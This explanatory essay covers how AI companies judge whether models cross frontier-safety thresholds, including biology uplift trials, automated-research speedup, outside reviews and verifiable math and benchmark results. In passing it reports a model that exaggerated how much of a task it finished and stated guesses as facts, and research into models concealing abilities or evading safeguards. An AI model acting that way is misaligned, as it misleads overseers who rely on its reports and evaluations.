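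## How AI companies have decided whether a threshold was crossed

AI developers already have to make these judgments at every major release, and they usually judge their own models. The largest developers each have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. All three follow the if-then form, but the company chooses the tests and often decides how much evidence is enough only after seeing the results.

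### From test to verdict

Anthropic has published the most detail about its procedure, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8. The company first tests several snapshots of a model from different points in its training. For biology, these include a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous questions will score below its real ability. The evidence includes automated tests, trials that measure how much it helps people, and red teaming, in which experts try to misuse the model.

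Staff then write up the results in a system card for each new model and in a longer Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months and covers all the company's released models and some that it uses only internally. Specialists draft the Risk Report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies already create.

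Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusion. This rule is somewhat circular, because if Anthropic concludes that no model has crossed the threshold, it doesn't have to let outsiders check that conclusion. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review itself, although it had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

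Anthropic then publishes a redacted version of the report and must disclose each redaction. At least 200 employees see the full text. If research speeds up just after the date one report covers, the public may wait six months or more for the next. The policy shortens that wait to 30 days if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analyzed publicly.

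OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do, and top management decides. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, and the company runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one.

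### How the rules changed in 2025 and 2026

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Splits its threshold for automated AI research into two levels and adds one for helping state weapons programs |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops its "low" and "medium" risk levels and keeps High and Critical |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrows the security standard for its next level of safeguards, so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
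| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Sharpens the definitions of its critical levels and describes its risk assessments in more detail |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrites the whole policy and introduces Risk Reports |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Revises the automated-research threshold and gives the Trust a role in outside review |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, merges two risk domains and adds a section on governance |
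| May 2026 | Anthropic | Revises the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Revises the automated-research threshold again |

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI began studying whether models could conceal their abilities or evade safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document explaining how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

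The February 2026 rewrite was the largest change. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do as a company from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic also moved away from fixed tests in October 2024, when it began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold instead. It explained that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Those are fair reasons, but dropping fixed tests loses the main advantage of a resolution criterion. When Anthropic decided in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher biology threshold, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and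 Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have changed it.

### Biology: acting on a failed rule-out

In 2025, three companies made the best-known decisions about whether a model had crossed a biology threshold, all within ten weeks of each other. None concluded that its model had definitely crossed the threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if it was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold or if the stronger safeguards were in place. In one trial, small groups of people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic judged this close enough to its level of concern that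 it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed it, but it added the stronger safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

OpenAI followed on July 17 with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it would treat the model as High as a precaution. Its biology tests were mainly written questions about laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which can't show what a novice could do in a lab.

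Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on August 1. In some weapons scenarios, the model had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert level that Google sets below the threshold. Google added safeguards and said it needed to evaluate the model further.

The public learned of all three verdicts on release day. The companies would have needed something like the eight-week Active Site trial to find out whether novices could use these models in a laboratory.

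It is still unclear whether much newer models have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 came out in September, more than 15 months after Opus 4. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic still concluded only that the model "may" cross the threshold, and continued to treat it as if it had. The company says that once the right safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed. That is a reasonable use of its staff's time, but it doesn't tell governments how dangerous a similar model without safeguards would be.

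Anthropic has a higher biology threshold for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to a new weapon. The evidence on Mythos 5.1 was mixed. Biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. In a 16-hour exercise on protecting crops from an engineered pathogen, graders couldn't reliably tell specialists' plans from those of generalists who used the model, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, citing its lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only an expert would catch. But it gave the model broader biology safeguards than its weaker models have.

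The same reasoning now applies outside biology. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and said it had reached that conclusion only the night before. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

### Why people who disagree can support the same safeguards

People can support the same safeguards without agreeing on the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, and agreeing on that probability doesn't guarantee that they will agree on safeguards. Let *p* be the probability, *L* the loss that safeguards would prevent if the model has crossed, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, which the company pays whether or not the model has crossed. Safeguards are worth their cost when *pL* is greater than *C*.

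If *L* is a hundred times *C*, the break-even probability is 1%. Someone who puts *p* at 5% expects safeguards to avert a loss of 5*C*, and someone who puts it at 60% expects them to avert 60*C*. Both should therefore favor safeguards without first having to agree about biology.

They may still disagree about *L* and *C*. Safeguards avert less harm if an attacker can switch to another company's model or download one without filters. If this reduces *L* to ten times *C*, the break-even probability rises to 10%, and the person who said 5% no longer supports the safeguards. A vaccine researcher whose legitimate questions keep getting blocked may also estimate a much higher *C* than the developer does.

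For automated AI research, a company that slows down while its competitors carry on may avert little harm, so *L* may be only twice *C*. The break-even probability is then 50%, so the people who said 5% and 60% would disagree about whether to slow down and would have to settle the facts. Anthropic made a similar argument for its February 2026 rewrite, saying that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

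### Automated AI research: from staff surveys to a forecast

Anthropic considers its automated-research threshold met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

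Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, a ninefold gain. A year at twice the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its output.

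According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is an impact equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the Critical threshold is sustained progress at five times the 2024 pace. A company whose progress had doubled could therefore have crossed Anthropic's threshold while remaining well short of this fivefold speedup.

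For a while Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of its own staff. Its models had mastered most of its automated tests of research skill, so the tests could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. The company asked employees who used a new model whether it could do the job of a junior researcher, and how much more productive it made them.

| Model | Staff asked | Could it replace a junior researcher? | Reported productivity |
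|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | None said yes | Median gain of 100%, mean of 220% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | None said yes, even with three months of better tools | Median gain of 100%, mean of 152% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | One said it already could, and four gave it even odds with three months of better tools | About four times the level without AI |

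Anthropic arrived at the count of zero for Opus 4.6 after follow-up conversations. Some employees had at first given answers more favorable to the model, but Anthropic reported that they had been thinking of an easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Following up makes sense because people misread survey questions. But if a company goes back only to the people whose answers would trigger the threshold, the count can fall but not rise. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the original answers and said it suspected a similar conversation would lower them.

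Even a perfect survey of 16 people would be weak evidence. If 17% of all staff thought the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would contain none of them about one time in 20. People's estimates of their own productivity are also unreliable. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed now.

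METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's case that the February models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this case, much of which rested on evidence the public could not see, and it faults the survey's sample size, questions and framing. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. The review came out in May, about two and a half months after the rewritten policy introduced risk reports.

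By September Anthropic had stopped running the automated research tests. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold because the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers in daily work and the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Staff found that the model often stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how much of a task it had finished. Anthropic withheld many of the internal measures, so outsiders could only partly check its conclusion.

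The verdict changed on November 5, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk from the models in use on July 15 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic had described the acceleration as less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

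A factor of 1.97 is not meaningfully different from 2 when the measurements are this uncertain. In Anthropic's ninefold example, it would mean a yearly gain of about 76 times instead of 81. METR's October interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 would mean a gain of anywhere from 17 to 729 times. The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump and otherwise steady progress, whereas adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises one estimate of the speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

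Zinner traces the change through the filings Anthropic made as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On November 2, the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On November 10, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

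The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's pace. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. But Mowshowitz objected to the verdict on the model because METR had estimated a nearly twofold speedup only days earlier.

The policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects, which makes sense because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time benchmarks show it. If Anthropic crossed the threshold by July 15, it took almost four months to say so, long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to roughly double at the recent pace. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it redacted some of the forecasts from METR's assessment.

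The determination has not led automatically to a pause. At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of critical AI development, and systematic checks of how its models behave. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

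### Objections and the companies' replies

The most obvious objection is that the companies judge themselves. A developer that declares a threshold crossed may have to spend money, delay a product or accept more scrutiny, and its executives and staff usually own shares in it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes Google, calling the company's new governance section thin.

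Anthropic writes that third parties overseeing all the leading developers would probably be the best judges of whether safety arguments are adequate. Until such third parties exist, it is experimenting with outside review and lets staff report violations anonymously. It has also allowed METR to publish conclusions that Anthropic did not agree with. But when METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

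The November determination also exposed a gap in the review rule. The rule requires outside review when a report covers a *model* that crosses the automated-research threshold, but Anthropic based its determination on its pace and on future models. A strict reader could argue that the requirement doesn't apply yet. Anthropic's separate plans for this threshold include outside review, so the gap may not matter in practice.

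Critics also object that companies can rewrite a threshold as they approach it. Anthropic added its automated-research threshold in October 2024, split it in March 2025, and changed it three times between February and July 2026. The July revision specified that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic replies that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to put into words. It argues that if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, progress may continue at the same rate instead of accelerating dramatically. This reasoning is coherent, and Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months after the revision. As of December 2, it still listed the July version as current.

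Companies can also change the safeguards that a threshold requires. On May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic applied its security standard to Claude Opus 4, it changed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing the model. Even if this reasoning is right, outsiders would have found it more convincing if Anthropic had made the change a year earlier.

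Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, is more sympathetic. It says honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company could answer part of this criticism by applying both its old and new thresholds to one release after each change, so that outsiders could see whether the new wording had changed the conclusion.

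## Independent tests and machine-checked results

Outsiders struggle to check the developers' verdicts because the developers hold most of the evidence. When people can check a public result themselves, they can agree on it within days, whatever they think of the company that produced it. The clearest examples in 2026 came from mathematics and computer science.

### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published around the start of August 2026, presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. OpenAI also published proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. It put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution.

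On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. This time it also disclosed how many problems the model had tried, which was about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error broke an argument in one paper and the other two relied on its construction. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena. This is only weak evidence in Lean's favor, because the three papers shared a single error and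 more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code.

Specialists started sorting the results at once. On October 7, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow listed three highlights in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) and marked two as formalized in Lean. He warned that nobody had fully verified the proofs yet, but readers could already see which ones a computer had checked.

### What a proof checker verifies

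Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof as code. Lean then checks that each step follows from the ones before, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and nobody has to judge whether the argument sounds convincing.

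Human review of a proof can be slow. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to formalize the proof so that a computer could check it, and the project finished in 2014.

But Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed but reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because Lean would then accept a correct proof of something too weak.

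Of about 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code in the October papers, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, so this isn't deception, but the presence of Lean code doesn't show that Lean has checked a paper's main theorem.

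A specialist can usually compare a short formal statement with the original in minutes, but long ones are harder. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These are part of a library of more than 250,000 lines, so a reader checking the statement could skip about 98% of the code, but Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made the formal statement false.

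People also have to run the code. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Xena's author ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine from Anthropic with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean itself can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) described two ways of evaluating the same piece of text in Lean that gave contradictory answers. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits, a security firm, could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. A skeptic can reasonably ask whether a proof depends on such a bug, but experts can investigate that narrow question quickly.

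### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which many results in computer science had depended on. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition joins three yes-or-no variables, or their opposites, with "or". Trying every combination of *n* variables takes about 2^*n* steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some fixed *c* above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

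OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of order *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). The factor log log *n*/√(log *n*) shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so however small *c* is, the exponent eventually falls below *cn*, which refutes the hypothesis. But the factor shrinks slowly. With base-2 logarithms and no extra constant, it is about 0.66 when *n* is 2^100 and 0.13 when *n* is 2^10,000. The algorithm therefore matters for theory but probably won't help solve practical 3-SAT problems.

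By October 28, Anthropic had released its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. That day, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

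Lean could convince mathematicians that the theorem was true, but the simpler proofs helped them understand why. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to follow the argument. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, pointed readers to a simpler proof again. OpenAI also arranged for the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to verify and study the work, along with Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis.

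Experts could also agree quickly on what the algorithm did not imply. Fortnow pointed out that it gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Results that relied on ETH have lost their support, but they may still be true.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

A proof shows that an AI system succeeded at least once, while a benchmark can show how often it succeeds on problems that somebody else chose. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, contains unpublished mathematics problems with definite answers that a computer can grade. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 48 problems.

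When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives it as 6.25%, or three problems out of 48. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated about 14 months after launching it.

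OpenAI paid for the benchmark, which raises the worry that it trained its models on the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 and that Epoch AI holds back the other 20. A model trained on the visible problems should do better on those, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of them (25%) and 11 of the hidden ones (55%). These samples are small, and the comparison doesn't show that Astra wasn't trained on the visible problems. But if the revised tier has a similar split, a model can't score 97.6% without solving nearly all the hidden problems too.

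Benchmark developers can also make mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the group found faults affecting two of the problems. One was in the grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the models' existing answers without repeating the test, which is an advantage over trials with human participants.

Even a score that everyone can verify depends on the setup. Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with the standard harness. ARC Prize measured 99.9%, at a lower cost of $19,000, with a harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the higher figure in its summary. Because ARC Prize published both, people can debate which setup is more relevant without accusing anyone of fabricating a score.

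### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon covers more kinds of work than a mathematics benchmark, but it takes more interpretation. METR has people complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives an AI model the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures, which usually falls as the tasks get longer. In a simple form of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

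*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the time horizon at 50% success and *b* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how long a task one can trust them with:

| Success rate | Horizon if *b* = 1 | Horizon if *b* = 0.5 |
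|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 45 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 20 minutes | 9 minutes |

In METR's original results, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Higher success rates are probably more useful for judging when AI can replace a worker, but the 50% horizon may matter more for assessing the threat from an attacker who can try repeatedly.

The method is fast because METR can time people on the tasks before a model exists. A new model then only has to attempt the tasks, so METR could estimate Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in the month of its release. METR's original method calculates the interval around an estimate by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that is more than a year of progress. A 24-hour threshold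 would have fallen well inside the interval.

The intervals widen as models improve, because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model solves almost every task, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the longest tasks, and METR has to extrapolate. Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. If three people each spent a 160-hour working month on each of 20 tasks, the total would be 9,600 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

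Critics also question METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. Its testers usually haven't worked on the project behind a task, and an employee who knows the code might finish much sooner. An AI system with a four-hour horizon may therefore be doing work that takes a new contractor four hours but a regular employee one. METR accepts that its times describe people with little context. It replied to the complaint that its tasks are too tidy by saying that models did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate.

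METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer, by METR's estimate, and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America. The models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Kinniment and colleagues write in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and they now report a separate capability index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon.

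The judgment tasks also show a general bias in quick tests. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best when a computer can grade the answers, and outsiders can check those answers fastest too. Experts will therefore tend to agree first about the abilities where AI is most advanced.

### Two days with OpenAI's loss data

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published measurements of the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The exponential of the loss is called perplexity and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to use the measure for shared safety standards, and he thought this was urgent enough to justify showing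 competitors where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%.

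Outsiders can redo this calculation from the published points, but they can't check the points themselves because OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which other people don't have. The steeper line also covers less than a year of models.

People disagreed about the cause almost immediately. AI may be speeding up the research that improves models, but in *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) offered a more ordinary explanation. gw suggested that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and then a model from around March 2026 combined two years of research at once. OpenAI could also apply computing power that it hadn't been able to use well before. gw didn't insist that this was true but thought METR should have included it as the default explanation. If OpenAI was using up a backlog, the decline should slow again in 2027, but if AI is speeding up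 research, compounding progress should keep it steep.

A sudden fall in loss does not mean an equally sudden rise in what finished models can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4 and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback, according to Lorica, is that a limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

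On December 5, METR suggested why the loss had broken its trend while two capability indexes, Epoch AI's ECI and METR's own MCI, had not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. METR presented it in a note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Establishing that the loss had broken its trend took two days, but experts were still working out what the break meant two weeks later.

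That is still quick compared with METR's investigation of Anthropic, which took several months of work with inside access, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The investigators saw far more evidence than OpenAI published, but METR had to accept redactions because Anthropic didn't want to help its competitors. Outsiders could argue about all the evidence OpenAI released.

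### From a correct result to a crossed threshold

Checking can settle that a proof is correct or that a model gave the right answer, but a threshold usually also depends on other facts, such as how much people helped. Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input, but the proof would look the same if researchers had supplied the main idea. Terence Tao raised the same problem about the Olympiad results. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". Some researchers objected that they couldn't use the model behind the release.

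An independent group could settle much of the disagreement by choosing the problems itself. Suppose it gives a company 50 unpublished problems, watches the model work with no help beyond a fixed prompt, and records every attempt. If the model solves five, its success rate on problems of that kind is probably between about 3% and 22%. The range is wide, but experts would not have to wonder whether the company had hidden failures or helped the model.

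The result would still cover only mathematics. Proving theorems is part of AI research, but so is deciding which experiments are worth running, and METR's tests suggest that models are much weaker at that. In cybersecurity, a computer can often check whether an attack works, and OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench. To judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, experts would also need to know how well defended real targets are and how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so experts would need a laboratory trial to find out whether a novice could carry out a model's plan.

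## Pooling the judgments of many experts

When nobody can check a claim quickly, researchers can ask many experts for probabilities and combine the answers. Structured versions of this process are called expert elicitation. A laboratory trial of whether a new model helps novices takes months, but a group of biologists can estimate the probability within days. How much to trust their combined estimate depends on how the organizers collected and combined the judgments, and on how well the same people have predicted AI developments before.

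### Collecting the judgments

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed during the Cold War. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological capabilities. An organizer recruits perhaps 20 experts, who separately give a probability that it has and a short explanation. The organizer then sends everyone the median, the range and the arguments, without names, and invites them to revise their answers. Experts whose answers stay far from the median usually have to explain why. The process ends after a fixed number of rounds, often three, or when the answers stop changing.

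Anonymity in a Delphi study makes it harder for a famous professor to dominate and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. But each round often takes two to four weeks, because the organizer has to wait for late replies and write the summary. Including recruitment, the study usually takes two to six months, so developers may have released better models before it ends.

Experts also drop out, which can look like agreement. Suppose five experts say 40% and five say 5%, for a mean of 22.5%. If three of those who said 5% stop replying, the mean rises to 30% and the panel looks more united, though nobody has changed their mind.

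*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI, conducted between 2014 and 2024. The studies covered health care, manufacturing and general capability development, which are much broader subjects than whether one model has crossed one threshold. The paper also describes Real-Time AI Delphi, a 2025 proposal by Calleo and Pilla in which generative AI helps experts reach consensus and might reduce delay and dropout. If an AI system summarizes the arguments, someone should check that the summaries are fair, especially when the subject is how dangerous AI is.

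The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) lets the experts talk to each other. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates and leads a discussion, mainly to share evidence and find out whether people have understood the question differently. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these, usually by taking the mean. The experts don't have to agree. The process can take as little as a day or two in a workshop, but typically takes several weeks with a remote group.

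For thresholds, the discussion is probably worth the loss of anonymity. If one biologist thinks "novice" includes a chemistry graduate and another doesn't, they may exchange anonymous estimates for several rounds without discovering that they define the word differently.

A standing panel saves time by recruiting people once and surveying them repeatedly. The organizers can add a question about a new model to the next survey and see whether the same people have changed their minds. But experts recruited to forecast AI in general may know little about virology.

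### Combining the numbers

The organizer then needs a rule for pooling the experts' probabilities, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. One option is the weighted mean, the sum of all the *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the weight given to expert *i* and the weights add up to 1. Another is the median, the middle answer.

To take the geometric mean of odds, the organizer first converts each expert's probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20% becomes 0.25. The organizer then raises each expert's odds to the power *w*ᵢ and multiplies the results to get the pooled odds *O*. The pooled probability is *O*/(1 + *O*).

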